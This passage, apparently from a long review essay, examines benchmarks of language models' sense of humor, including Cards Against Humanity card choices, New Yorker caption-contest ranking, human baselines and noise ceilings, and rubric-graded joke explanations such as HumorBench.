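The most informative results from 2026 come from *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, April), which tested five language models on the party game Cards Against Humanity. In the game, a black card carries a sentence with a blank, and players fill it with a white card, usually a crude one. In the online version, a single player sees one black card and ten white cards and picks the white card that makes the funniest joke. *Cards Against LLMs* gave the five models the same choices.

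They started with 148,497 rounds that people had played for fun between November 2023 and April 2025. They dropped rounds that the player had skipped, finished in under 10 seconds or spent more than two minutes on, and randomly sampled 4,947 of the rest. Each model played every round twice, with the white cards in a new random order the second time. They told the models that profanity and political incorrectness were fine, and asked for "the single funniest white card" with no explanation.

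The models agreed with the human player in 13% to 18% of rounds, where chance is 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, followed by Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 behind. By the calculation used above for captions, these scores correspond to about 55% to 62% accuracy in two-way comparisons. The frontier models of early 2026 therefore did no better with these cards than the models of 2024 and 2025 did with widely separated captions.

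All five did worse than a simple rule. Fettach and colleagues counted how often players had chosen each white card in 84,110 other rounds, then always picked the most popular of the ten cards. This rule ignored the black card and agreed with the player 19.11% of the time. A more elaborate program, which used numerical summaries of the text on both cards and labels for the white card's topics, reached only 19.77%.

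The comparison with the popularity rule wasn't quite fair, because the rule drew on tens of thousands of choices by the same audience and the models had no such data. It still shows that a model could score 19% on this test by choosing popular cards, regardless of the jokes they make.

Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because only one player judged each round and we can't tell from the data how often a second player would have agreed. If players rarely agree, 18% could be close to the noise ceiling, the best score any judge could reach.

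#### Do the models share a sense of humor?

Pairs of models chose the same card in 21.4% to 44.9% of rounds, more often than any model agreed with the players. Fettach and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have converged to some extent on a sense of humor that people don't share. I would be more cautious, because the human choices came from many people, including 824 players in the half of the rounds where players could be identified. Two of those players might agree with each other no more often than a player agrees with a model.

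The models were also fairly inconsistent. Given the same ten cards in a different order, Grok 4 repeated its choice 63.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 49.5%. Some of this inconsistency comes from deliberate randomness in how the models produced their answers, and some from position bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 strongly favored the third card, Grok 4 the last, and Claude Opus 4.5 the early ones. The other two models had weaker biases that were still far too large to be chance. Position bias can't explain the agreement between models, though, because Fettach and colleagues compared runs in which the cards were in different orders.

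A shared preference for certain topics can explain some of it. For every model except GPT-5.2, cards about bodies and bodily functions made up 31% to 40% of choices, compared with 21% for people, and sexual cards made up 29% to 38%, compared with 24%. All five models chose fewer cards than people did about politics and society (6% to 8%, against 14%) and about identity (3% to 5%, against 10%). Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models less likely to choose the more transgressive jokes. That could explain why the models chose fewer cards about politics and identity, but not why four of them chose more sexual cards than people did.

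To find out how far such habits go, the researchers built a statistical model of each language model's choices, known as a conditional logit. It gives each white card a score s, which adds up weights for the card's topics and its position in the list. The predicted probability of choosing card k is then

exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_10))

The researchers fitted the weights on 80% of the rounds and tested the predictions on the rest. The logit had no information about the black card, so it could not take the joke into account. It still predicted 36.1% of Grok 4's choices, 35.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 33.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's, compared with 10% by chance. It was less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5 (24.4%) and GPT-5.2 (17.1%).

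The figure for Grok 4 is more than half the rate at which it agreed with itself. A good part of its apparent judgment of jokes was a tendency to pick certain kinds of card in certain positions. This doesn't prove that it ignored the black card, since a card about bodily functions may be funny after almost any prompt.

### Is predicting taste part of understanding humor?

In all these tests, the right answer is the one that contest voters, a few editors or one card player preferred. A ranking score therefore measures how well a model predicts one audience's taste.

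A defender of ranking tests could reply that predicting which jokes people will find funnier is part of understanding humor. A comedian who can explain every joke in her act but can't tell which will get the biggest laugh is missing something important about comedy. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that creative work depends on knowing what particular groups of people like, and that models need much more data on human preferences to learn this.

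People who saw the cartoons predicted the crowd's favorites far better than the caption-only model did, and they could hardly have done so without understanding the jokes. A caption that makes no sense with its cartoon is unlikely to win many votes.

However, skill at predicting taste often doesn't rise and fall with understanding, as it should if one were simply part of the other. The popularity rule, which involves no understanding of the jokes, beat five frontier models at predicting players' choices. An expert judged that o1-preview's explanations captured the humor of a caption more than 85% of the time, but giving GPT-4o those explanations raised its accuracy at choosing the funnier caption only from 73% to 76%. The experts who averaged 61.6% on close pairs included famous cartoonists and the contest's founder, and it is hard to believe that they didn't get the jokes.

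The models may mostly lack information about the audience, which a witty person who had never read *The New Yorker* would also lack. Describing the audience in a prompt helped little. The best persona raised GPT-4o's score by three points, or six pairs out of 200. Examples of an audience's choices seem to work better. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a joke-writing competition, reports that programs trained on people's choices between pairs of jokes predicted such choices more reliably than a language model that was simply asked which joke was better.

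The comedian's skill is real, but it depends on knowing a particular audience as well as knowing jokes, so a fair test of it would tell the model who the audience is. The prompt in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* comes close, asking for the caption that "humans found funnier" in the *New Yorker* contest. Vural and colleagues also name the contest, but ask only which caption "is funnier". A model that answers that question by a consistent standard of its own will lose points wherever that standard differs from the voters'.

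## Human raters as the standard of comparison

In April 2026, OpenAI's o3 matched 83.3% of captions to their cartoons. That is 11 points below the people Hessel and colleagues tested and 30 points above the people Vural and colleagues tested, though both groups answered the same kind of question. Whether o3 beats humans at matching therefore depends on which group it is compared with, and the ranking tests have the same problem.

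### Who took the tests

Three studies give human scores on the caption tests.

| Study | People | Questions | What they saw | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessel and colleagues, 2023 | 3: two of the authors and a person familiar with the project | 100 matching and 100 ranking each | Cartoon (models: cartoon or description) | Matching 94.0%; crowd's favorites 83.7%; editors' choices 64.6% |
| Vural and colleagues, 2026 | 21 graduate students from the research group | 15 per task | Cartoon (most models: cartoon) | Matching 53.0%; ranking 65.6%; top ten or rank 1000, 54.7%; rank 30 or 300, 52.3% |
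| Vural and colleagues, 2026 | 1 caption professional on the research team | Probably 15 per task | Cartoon (most models: cartoon) | Matching 100%; ranking 100%; top ten or rank 1000, 60%; rank 30 or 300, 40% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | 5 contest experts | 50 pairs of each kind | Cartoon (models: description, explanations and solved examples) | Rank 1 or 1000: average 78%, best 85.3%; rank 30 or 300: average 61.6%, best 68% |

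The students were unpaid volunteers who filled in an online form. Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and the contest's creator, was the best of the five contest experts.

Many benchmarks offer less than this. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for the number of people, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any differences between their test and the model's. Vural and colleagues give most of that for the students, but their account of the expert leaves out the number of questions.

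None of these people were sampled from the general public. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes drawing the human baseline from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the AI. That standard would work well for matching but would be odd for ranking, where the right answers come from people who vote on *New Yorker* captions. A representative sample could score badly on ranking because most adults don't share those voters' taste.

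### Why the scores conflict

The gap in matching accuracy, between 94% and 53%, is too large to come from luck in which questions were chosen. The three people in Hessel and colleagues' study got only about 6% of nearly 300 randomly chosen questions wrong, so they would get about one wrong in a random set of 15. Most of the gap must come from differences between the people tested.

Two of the three people whose scores served as the human comparison had helped build the test. One of the paper's authors had also written explanations of 651 of the jokes, and if that author took the test, some of the answers would have been familiar. The researchers never used a caption in more than one question, so that nobody could answer by elimination.

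The students belonged to a research group in Turkey, and the captions depend heavily on knowledge of American life. Vural and colleagues reproduce one matching item with a caption about having an appendectomy on *General Hospital*, which makes little sense to anyone who doesn't know the show is an American soap opera. They conclude that understanding the contest's humor requires long familiarity with the form. But they don't report the students' first languages, and unfamiliarity with American English and television could explain the low score just as well.

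The two groups were much closer on ranking than the table suggests. In Hessel and colleagues' data, about 30% of ranking items use a crowd favorite and the rest use an editors' finalist. When weighted in those proportions, the scores of their three people average about 70%, compared with 65.6% for the students.

The professional's perfect score on ranking needs a different explanation. Most of the better captions in that test were finalists, which the magazine published, and someone who has followed the contest for years has probably seen many of them. Vural and colleagues don't name the expert, but Mankoff is a co-author. If he was the expert, he may have recognized finalists he had helped choose. The expert had no access to the answers during the test but could still have remembered the published captions, much as a model can be contaminated by test items in its training data.

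Memory would help less on the harder pairs, because most of those captions never reached the final. The expert scored 60% and 40% on those pairs. Vural and colleagues offer another reason, that professionals value originality and craft while the crowd prefers jokes that are easy to get. If that were the full explanation, the students should have done well on the crowd's choices, but they were barely above chance. The five experts in the study by Zhou and colleagues also agreed with the crowd 78% of the time on widely separated pairs, which doesn't look like the result of conflicting tastes.

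People and models are often given different tests, even within one paper. In one such paper, GPT-4 matched captions to cartoons using written descriptions that included the incongruity, while people saw only the drawings.

Zhou and colleagues asked their experts for their own judgment, telling them to "select the caption that is the funniest for the cartoon", but scored the answers against the crowd's ratings. The models, by contrast, got five solved examples that showed what the crowd liked. The experts might have scored higher if they had been trying to predict the crowd's ratings.

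### What 15 questions can show

Vural and colleagues write that the expert completed "the same held-out matching and ranking items" as the models. This could mean the full test sets of 300 to 385 questions, but the expert much more likely answered 15 questions per task, as in the user study. The expert's scores of 60% and 40% are exactly 9 and 6 out of 15, whereas on the harder sets, which have 350 pairs each, only about one in seven possible scores is a whole percentage. A perfect score on 385 pairs would also be very surprising.

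Luck can strongly affect a score on only 15 questions. An expert who would get 78% right over thousands of questions has a 2.4% chance (0.78^15) of getting all 15 right. Statisticians usually treat 78% as about the lowest long-run rate compatible with a perfect score, because a lower rate would make that score too unlikely. The same reasoning gives a range for the other scores. The numbers of ranking answers for Hessel and colleagues' group are estimates based on the makeup of their dataset.

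| Result | Score | Compatible true rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, matching or ranking: 15 of 15 | 100% | 78% to 100% |
| Expert, top ten or rank 1000: 9 of 15 | 60% | 32% to 84% |
| Expert, rank 30 or 300: 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| Three people, matching: about 300 answers | 94.0% | 91% to 96% |
| Three people, crowd's favorites: about 80 answers | 83.7% | 74% to 90% |
| Three people, editors' choices: about 210 answers | 64.6% | 58% to 71% |

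The expert's scores on the harder pairs are consistent with guessing, but also with the averages of 78% and 61.6% that Zhou and colleagues' experts achieved. The drop from 15 correct answers to 9 is probably real, though. If the expert were equally good at both tests, all six errors would fall in the same test only about 2% of the time.

The last row of the table weakens a well-known result. Hessel and colleagues report that a fine-tuned GPT-3 predicted the editors' choices better than people did, by 69.8% to 64.6%. But 69.8% is inside the range for the people, so the model's lead could be luck. On the crowd's favorites, GPT-4's 73.3% is just outside the range, so these three people probably were better than the model, though the size of their lead is uncertain.

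Testing more people doesn't make up for having too few questions. Twenty-one students answering 15 questions each gives about 300 answers per task, as many as Hessel and colleagues collected for matching. But if the students all answered the same 15, as the description of the study suggests, a few unusually hard cartoons would lower everyone's score. If the share of students who got a question right typically varied by 25 points from one question to the next, the students' 53% score would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, however many students took part. Vural and colleagues report error ranges for their own models but not for the people.

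### Did a model beat the experts?

Zhou and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on contest votes, and it picked the crowd's favorite 82.4% of the time. They are inconsistent about how that compares with their experts. They write in the caption to their results table that the model "even outperforms the best human expert", but in the text that it "still slightly underperforms" Mankoff, and in the abstract that it matches world-renowned experts. Elsewhere they put expert performance at 90%, citing the same table, in which no expert figure is that high.

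The numbers in the table support the text, with Mankoff scoring 85.3%, about three points more than the model. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 2.9 points for his score, 1.2 for the model's, and about 3.1 for the gap between them, so the gap is almost no evidence of which is better. To detect a true gap of three points reliably, each would have to judge about 2,500 pairs, or somewhat fewer if both judged the same ones.

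Even Mankoff's score of 85.33% is hard to reconcile with the reported sample size. Each expert supposedly judged 50 pairs of each kind, so the score should be a multiple of 2%. Instead, it matches 128 correct out of 150, and the printed standard error also fits 150 judgments. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the additional 100 judgments.

The experts also had a slightly easier test on the wide pairs. They compared the crowd's top caption with the one ranked 1000, while the model compared any caption from ranks 1–10 with any from ranks 1000–1009. The top caption should usually win by a wider margin than the tenth-best would. If both had judged identical pairs, the model might have compared a little better with the experts than the table suggests, but Zhou and colleagues don't report its score on the experts' pairs. For the close pairs, the experts' test (rank 30 against 300) was practically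 the same as the model's (ranks 30–39 against 300–309).

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that "superhuman" could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human at all, or humanity collectively. Whether the trained model's 82.4% is superhuman depends on which meaning is used. The score is far above the students' 54.7% on similar pairs and a few points above the average expert. It is below the best expert and the 84% that the five experts reached by majority vote, though both gaps are within the margin of error.

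An earlier critique of such claims, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), concluded that there was no real evidence that language models had surpassed people at understanding language. It added that, without properly designed comparisons, researchers couldn't claim that people were still ahead either. This second point applies to matching, where nobody has shown that o3 is worse than an ordinary American reader of the magazine, because none of these studies tested a group of such readers.

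### The noise ceiling

Human scores are often mistakenly treated as the maximum on ranking tests. Hessel and colleagues warn that a model could outscore humans on theirs, because no single person produced the right answers and tastes vary. The limit is the noise ceiling, which depends on whose preference the test uses as its answer.

In an invented example, a hundred players each see the same ten cards and pick the funniest. Twenty-five pick card A, 15 pick card B, 12 pick card C, and the other 48 split about evenly over the remaining seven cards. In the test, a judge must predict the pick of one of these players, drawn at random.

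If 25% of players pick card A, the favorite in a round, a judge that always predicts A will match a player's choice 25% of the time. Predicting any other card, or varying the prediction, will match less often. If the favorite in every round attracts 25% of players, no judge can score above 25% on average, however well it understands the jokes.

An ordinary player does much worse. If she simply picks the card she finds funniest, she matches another player only when both happen to like the same card. The chance of that is the sum of the squared shares:

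0.25² + 0.15² + 0.12² + 7 × (0.48/7)² ≈ 0.13

A typical human would score 13% on this invented test. If the crowd's favorite were the right answer instead, the best judge would score 100%.

| Judge (invented example) | Predicting one player's pick | Predicting the crowd's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the crowd's favorite | 25% | 100% |
| A typical player, who names her own favorite | 13% | 25% |

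The Cards Against Humanity test that Fettach and colleagues ran is of the first kind. Their models' scores of 13% to 18% would match or beat a typical human's in the invented game, even though they sound low. The real ceiling is unknown, but it must be about 20% or higher, because the program trained on players' choices reached 19.77%.

Caption-contest rankings are a test of the second kind, and their ceiling depends on how many people voted. Suppose 55% of all readers would prefer one caption to another. If seven people vote, the majority will pick that caption only 61% of the time, so a perfect judge of readers' taste would score 61% on pairs like this one. With 1,001 voters, the majority will pick it 99.9% of the time. The contest's leading captions get hundreds or thousands of ratings, so for widely separated pairs the ceiling must be close to 100%, well above any expert's score.

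Spangher and colleagues write a similar distinction into their model of preference, which adds up four parts:

preference = what a program can check + what written criteria can capture + shared taste that criteria miss + noise and personal taste

Averaging over many voters mostly cancels the last part. When the right answer is one person's choice, all of it remains, and understanding jokes doesn't help predict the portion that is pure chance. However, across the 42 kinds of judgment in the study, written criteria tended to miss more of the shared taste when more people were judging. A large vote therefore gives a more stable answer, but one that may be harder to explain to a model in a prompt.

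### How far people agree

Zhou and colleagues' experts offer the most direct evidence on individual taste. Two of them, chosen at random, picked the same caption in 77.3% of the widely separated pairs and 67.7% of the close ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues call this strong agreement in the main text, but fair to moderate in the appendix, where they use a measure that corrects for chance. The appendix's description is more accurate, because people who have spent years on this contest still disagree on about a third of the close pairs.

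On the close pairs, the experts agreed with each other (67.7%) more often than they agreed with the crowd (61.6%), so there were probably some pairs on which most experts preferred the caption that the crowd liked less. If most experts had sided with the crowd on every pair, experts would have agreed with the crowd at least as often as with each other. For example, on a pair where 80% of experts preferred the crowd's favorite, an expert would agree with the crowd 80% of the time, but two experts would agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

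Taking the majority vote of the five experts should cancel their individual quirks, but it raised their score on close pairs only from 61.6% to 66%. The remaining disagreement with the crowd seems to partly reflect a shared professional taste, though 50 pairs is too few to be strong evidence. On the wide pairs, the experts agreed with each other about as often as with the crowd.

Experts and crowds can differ far more than this. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares an AI judge's ratings of article summaries with those of an expert panel and a crowd panel. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Three human experts predicted the crowd's ratings just as badly, so the low correlation isn't specific to the model.

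The crowdworkers weren't answering at random either, since one worker's ratings correlated with the rest of the panel's at 0.61 to 0.63. Their ratings varied with the article being summarized but showed no sign of depending on which system had written the summary, whereas the experts' ratings clearly did. The two panels were apparently judging different things. The AI judge matched the experts moderately well but failed to match the crowd, so a test builder who used only one panel would have reported a result that depended on which one they chose.

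Evidence about culture is much weaker. Fettach and colleagues had survey answers from some of their players on gender, sexual orientation, race, politics, country and US state. They checked whether the models agreed more with some groups than with others and found no clear differences. But they had too few identifiable players to detect small differences, and most players were Western. They also measured how well the models match each group, which only indirectly indicates how well the groups match each other. The three caption studies don't compare people from different countries. The students' low matching score may reflect a cultural gap, but testing this would require giving American readers the same 15 questions.

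The contest's own voters may be the most useful comparison group for ranking. A researcher could take one voter who rated both captions in a pair, leave that voter's ratings out of the averages, and check whether the voter preferred the caption that the others rated higher. Repeating this over many voters would show how often an individual voter agrees with the rest. The same data would show how often two voters agree with each other, and so how well any judge could predict one voter's choice.

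## Explaining why a joke is funny

Asking a model to explain a joke can test whether it understood the joke without requiring it to predict anyone's taste. The first such test on the caption contest only partly did this, because Hessel and colleagues graded explanations by asking people which of two they preferred.

### Human explanations against GPT-4's

One of the paper's authors wrote most of the 651 reference explanations, aiming to explain each joke "as if to a friend who doesn't 'get it' yet". The explanations average 60 words. The author skipped any joke they didn't understand, so the set probably leaves out some of the hardest captions.

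For each of 130 jokes, three crowd workers compared the human reference explanation with one by GPT-4, without knowing which was which, and the majority picked the winner. GPT-4 had a written description of each cartoon and five solved examples. In this 2023 comparison, the human explanation won for 67.7% of the jokes. All three workers chose it for 39 jokes and GPT-4's for 8, and they split two to one on the other 83. The human explanation received about 64% of the individual votes.

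Some of those votes were about accuracy. When all three voters preferred the human explanation, GPT-4 had usually misunderstood the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 took the hole to be the modern architecture, but the caption refers to the cave.

Other votes were about style. In five of the eight unanimous wins for GPT-4, both explanations made the same point and differed only in how they expressed it. GPT-4 with five examples beat GPT-4 with none in 64.3% of pairs, and Hessel and colleagues suggest the examples may have helped partly by showing the model how detailed the reference explanations are. Humans beat GPT-4 by only a slightly larger margin, so it's hard to know how much of their lead reflects a better grasp of the jokes.

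The preference votes did at least depend on the cartoon. Voters preferred explanations from a T5-11B model given descriptions of the cartoons to those from one given only the captions in 84.7% of pairs. The same descriptions added only one to three points to T5-11B's ranking scores.

Hessel and colleagues also tried an automatic measure, BLEU-4, which scores a text from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a reference. GPT-3 scored 5.07 and GPT-4 scored 4.99, yet people preferred GPT-4's explanations in 93% of pairs. The BLEU scores are too close to favor GPT-3, but they also fail to reflect people's strong preference for GPT-4. Two good explanations of a joke can share few phrases, and a bad one can use most of the reference's words but still get the joke wrong.

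### Breaking a joke into facts

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the preference vote with a checklist. Its benchmark, HumorBench, contains about 300 captioned cartoons, some finalists from the caption contest and the rest published cartoons from the image library CartoonStock. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral description of the drawing and one to three rubric elements, which are facts that any correct explanation must include.

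One item comes from contest 167. A man with an American-flag pin on his suit is giving a speech in a forest clearing, and his audience includes a deer, a snake, a frog and some birds. The caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." The item has two elements:

1. The caption refers to the common insult of calling politicians weasels.
2. The word "weasel" has a double meaning, as an animal and as an insult.

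The model has to explain the joke in under 200 words. A second model, GPT-4o, then grades the explanation pass or fail on one element at a time, and the score is the share of elements that pass. If the model wrote that the candidate was trying to win over the forest animals by claiming to be one of them, its explanation would describe the scene correctly but fail both elements.

The two weasel elements overlap substantially because an explanation that gives the double meaning will almost always mention the insult. The benchmark's 499 elements therefore provide less independent information than 499 separate questions would.

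Narad and colleagues started with 655 elements and removed or rewrote those that the grader couldn't apply consistently. They had GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain each cartoon, graded every explanation ten times, and flagged an element if the ten verdicts disagreed by more than 30%. They repeated this until fewer than 5% were flagged. This made the scores more repeatable, but an element also passes the check if the grader makes the same mistake all ten times. The filter may also have removed some of the subtler jokes, if GPT-4o had trouble with those.

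A former chief cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* reviewed 30 randomly chosen elements and found them all fair. Even with no flaws in that sample, nearly one in ten elements in the full set could still be flawed. The reviewer also may not have been independent, because Mankoff, a co-author, once held that post.

A more serious weakness is that the grading instructions tell GPT-4o not to penalize "extra details or expansions", so a model that offers three readings of a joke, two of them wrong, can still pass as long as it doesn't contradict the element. A HumorBench score therefore measures how much of the joke an explanation covers but is a poor measure of how much of the explanation is true.

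### How the grader's mistakes change the scores

OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 87.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 all scored around 80%. The leaderboard on Narad and colleagues' project page is dated July 2025, so these results are not direct evidence about the models of late 2026.

The researchers checked the grader against 300 human expert judgments of explanations written by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with the experts 92% of the time. They report that it wrongly passed 14.8% of the elements missing from the explanations (the false positive rate) and wrongly failed 6.5% of the elements that were present (the false negative rate).

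The paper doesn't state those definitions, but the results for Gemini confirm them. The results fit 100 judgments in which the experts found 80 elements present and 20 missing, and the grader got 5 of the 80 and 2 of the 20 wrong. If the error rates were instead shares of the grader's passes and failures, Gemini would have passed only about 20 times in 100, far below its benchmark score.

When Narad and colleagues checked HumorBench's grader, it wrongly failed roughly 16 elements and wrongly passed roughly 8, so it slightly understated how well the three models did overall. They nevertheless call the grader lenient and advise readers to treat HumorBench scores as upper bounds, because its false positive rate is higher than its false negative rate. That conclusion would follow if explanations missed as many elements as they covered, but good explanations cover most of them, which leaves many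 more elements for the grader to wrongly fail than to wrongly pass.

If T is the true share of elements that a model covers, its expected score is

score = T × (1 − 0.065) + (1 − T) × 0.148

A score of 0.875 implies a T of about 0.92, meaning o3 would cover about 92 of every 100 elements and miss 8. The grader would wrongly fail six of the 92 and wrongly pass one of the 8, so it would count about 87 as covered.

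The two kinds of error cancel when T × 0.065 equals (1 − T) × 0.148, which happens when the true score, T, is about 69%. The published figure tends to be too low for models above that point and too high for models below it. For example, a model that truly covered 30% of the elements would score about 38%. The published figure can therefore be read as an upper bound for weak models, but not for the best ones.

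These corrections are rough. The false positive rate comes from fewer than 60 missing elements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 26%. This uncertainty hardly affects o3's corrected score, because its explanations have few missing elements for the grader to pass by mistake. Uncertainty in the false negative rate has a larger effect, putting o3's true score between about 89% and 97%. These estimates assume that GPT-4o graded o3 about as accurately as it graded the three models in the check.

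### What the models missed

Narad and colleagues also report scores on a hard subset of 100 elements that models most often missed.

| Model | All elements | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.5% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 80% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |

The hard-subset scores are low partly because the researchers chose the elements that these same models had failed. The percentages also don't fit a set of 100. Nearly all of them match a whole number out of 164 (84 for DeepSeek-R1), and the paper doesn't explain why.

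Some of the hard elements require a chain of inferences. In one cartoon, a woman sits up in bed next to a large snow globe with a snowman in it and says, "I think the Manhattan skyline is getting suspicious." The reader has to work out that her partner is another snow globe, containing the Manhattan skyline, and that she is cheating on it with the snowman. Only 17% of the models got this.

Other failures may have more to do with the required element than with the joke. In another cartoon, a bald man sits contentedly on a giant egg while one of two women having tea says she doesn't know how to tell him it's not his. To pass, an explanation must state that the man should know this, since humans don't lay eggs. Only 27% of models passed. A model could explain that the line treats the egg like a child of doubtful paternity and still fail for leaving out the obvious fact that humans don't lay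 eggs.

No model passed the element for a cartoon in which a distressed elf at a laptop says, "It's from Santa, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." The element is that Santa is a boss making an inappropriate advance on an employee. That is probably the intended joke, but the description also fits a message that is merely drunken or unhinged.

Narad and colleagues write that several of the hard examples are easy for humans, and conclude that people and language models reason in fundamentally different ways. But they report no human scores. Giving people the same 200 words to explain each joke, and grading them against the same elements, would show whether they mention elements such as the eggs.

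The type of humor explained little of the difficulty. Wordplay made up 24.4% of all elements and 19.0% of the hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance in a sample of this size. The shares of cultural references and shocking humor were nearly the same in both groups.

### Does skill at science carry over to jokes?

Models that did well on HumorBench also tended to do well on tests unrelated to humor, and Narad and colleagues take this as evidence that models' progress in science and mathematics transfers to understanding jokes. They compared HumorBench rankings with those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles; and LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

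The paper doesn't report how many models each correlation is based on, but the number can be inferred from the published p-values. The approximate intervals below are based on those inferred numbers. A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models identically.

| Compared with HumorBench | Rank correlation | Models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.74 | 9 | 0.14 to 0.94 |
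| ARC-AGI | 0.65 | 9 | −0.02 to 0.92 |
| ARC-AGI without OpenAI's o-series | 0.94 | 6 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| LM Arena | 0.71 | 7 | −0.08 to 0.95 |

The correlation of 0.94 means only that six models ranked in the same order on both tests, except that two adjacent models swapped places. Narad and colleagues left out the o-series models because those models' ARC-AGI scores came from versions trained for that test. They also describe the LM Arena correlation as notably lower than the others, but a sample of nine models or fewer is too small to establish that.

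Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that science and humor draw on the same skill. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so their scores on any two reasonable tests will rise together. A more informative comparison would include a second humor test, to see whether its scores correlate more strongly with HumorBench scores than GPQA scores do.

Training experiments give better evidence about the cause. DeepSeek-R1, which is built on DeepSeek-V3 with extra training in reasoning, scored 79.8%, compared with 72.2% for V3. But R1's extra training included material outside science, such as reading comprehension. R1-Zero, which learned to reason only from science, mathematics and programming problems, did nearly as well as R1 overall and matched its score of 51.2% on the hard subset. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, whose reasoning training covered only mathematics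 and code, also scored higher than the model it was built on.

R1-Zero and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus had an advantage in the grading, though. Both included their reasoning in their answers, and the grader received up to the last 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, while other models had been told to stay under 200 words. A longer answer is more likely to mention the required fact, and wrong guesses aren't penalized unless they contradict it. Training on mathematics may well help models explain jokes, but a fair test would grade only the final explanation.

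The results for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, don't fit well with the idea that reasoning ability transfers to humor. It scored 32.9% on the hard subset, ten points below GPT-4o, which does far less explicit reasoning. It also did worse than GPT-4o at picking the top caption out of ten. Explaining a cartoon takes a lot of general knowledge, and smaller models tend to have less of it.

Letting a model reason for longer had mixed effects. The o-series models and Qwen Plus generally improved at higher reasoning settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 80.4% without reasoning to 83.6% with a budget of 1,024 tokens, then got worse as the budget grew. The decline is puzzling because Claude usually stopped after a few hundred tokens, so a bigger budget shouldn't have changed much. The earlier rise could be chance, since it was only about three points on 499 elements.

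### From puns to the news

HumorBench covers one style of humor, the dry cartoon caption. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* compares four kinds of joke, with 150 of each. Its puns come from the 2017 SemEval competition, and the rest come from the most popular posts on Reddit's joke forum between 2008 and 2019.

Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 each explained all 600 jokes, using about 100 words per joke. One of the researchers, a linguist, spent about 40 hours rating the 4,800 explanations on separate 0-to-5 scales for accuracy and completeness. Adding a false claim to an otherwise correct explanation lowers the accuracy rating, and identifying a pun without giving both meanings lowers the completeness rating. HumorBench has no equivalent of the accuracy rating.

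The researchers counted an explanation as good if it scored at least 4 on both scales. Two students re-rated 320 of the explanations and agreed with the linguist 80.5% of the time on whether an explanation was good or poor. That level of agreement is adequate for comparing kinds of joke, but a difference of a few points between two models could be due to who rated them.

The last column of the table comes from the researchers' statistical model of what made an explanation good. They gave no figure for heterographic puns, so these must be the category they compared the others with. The column shows how often a language model that explained half of the heterographic puns well would succeed on each of the other kinds of joke.

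| Kind of joke | Example | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Homographic pun (one spelling, two meanings) | A joke on "croaked", meaning both spoke hoarsely and died | 64% |
| Heterographic pun (similar sound, different spelling) | Someone who swallowed food coloring has "dyed a little inside" | 50% (starting point) |
| Non-topical Reddit joke | A girlfriend is like the square root of −100, "a solid 10, but also imaginary" | 38% |
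| Topical Reddit joke | Mourners at Stan Lee's funeral should stay after the ceremony ends | 36% |

Heterographic puns are harder than homographic ones, probably because language models learn from spelling and have to infer how words sound. Models' explanations often described a punning word as sounding like a word it doesn't resemble at all.

To understand the Stan Lee joke, readers need to know that Lee co-created many of Marvel's superheroes and that Marvel's films have extra scenes after the credits. The researchers had predicted that topical jokes like this would be the hardest, and they report a significant drop compared with every other kind. Their statistical model doesn't support that claim for other Reddit jokes, since 36% and 38% are practically the same. The clear difference is between the short puns used in most earlier research and the jokes that Reddit users voted for.

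Topical jokes exposed the limits of small models. One joke depends on the 2018 "Tide Pod Challenge", in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry detergent capsules, and suggests that sales to these teenagers paid for a Super Bowl advertisement. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the larger Llama 3.1 all identified the reference. GPT-4o Mini's explanation was instead that teenagers are messy eaters, so their families buy more detergent.

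Across all four kinds of joke, models scored lower for completeness than for accuracy, so they left things out more than they made things up. GPT-4o did best overall. The reasoning models did poorly, but they were small Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so their scores are weak evidence of how well R1 itself explains jokes.

### Jokes in Chinese

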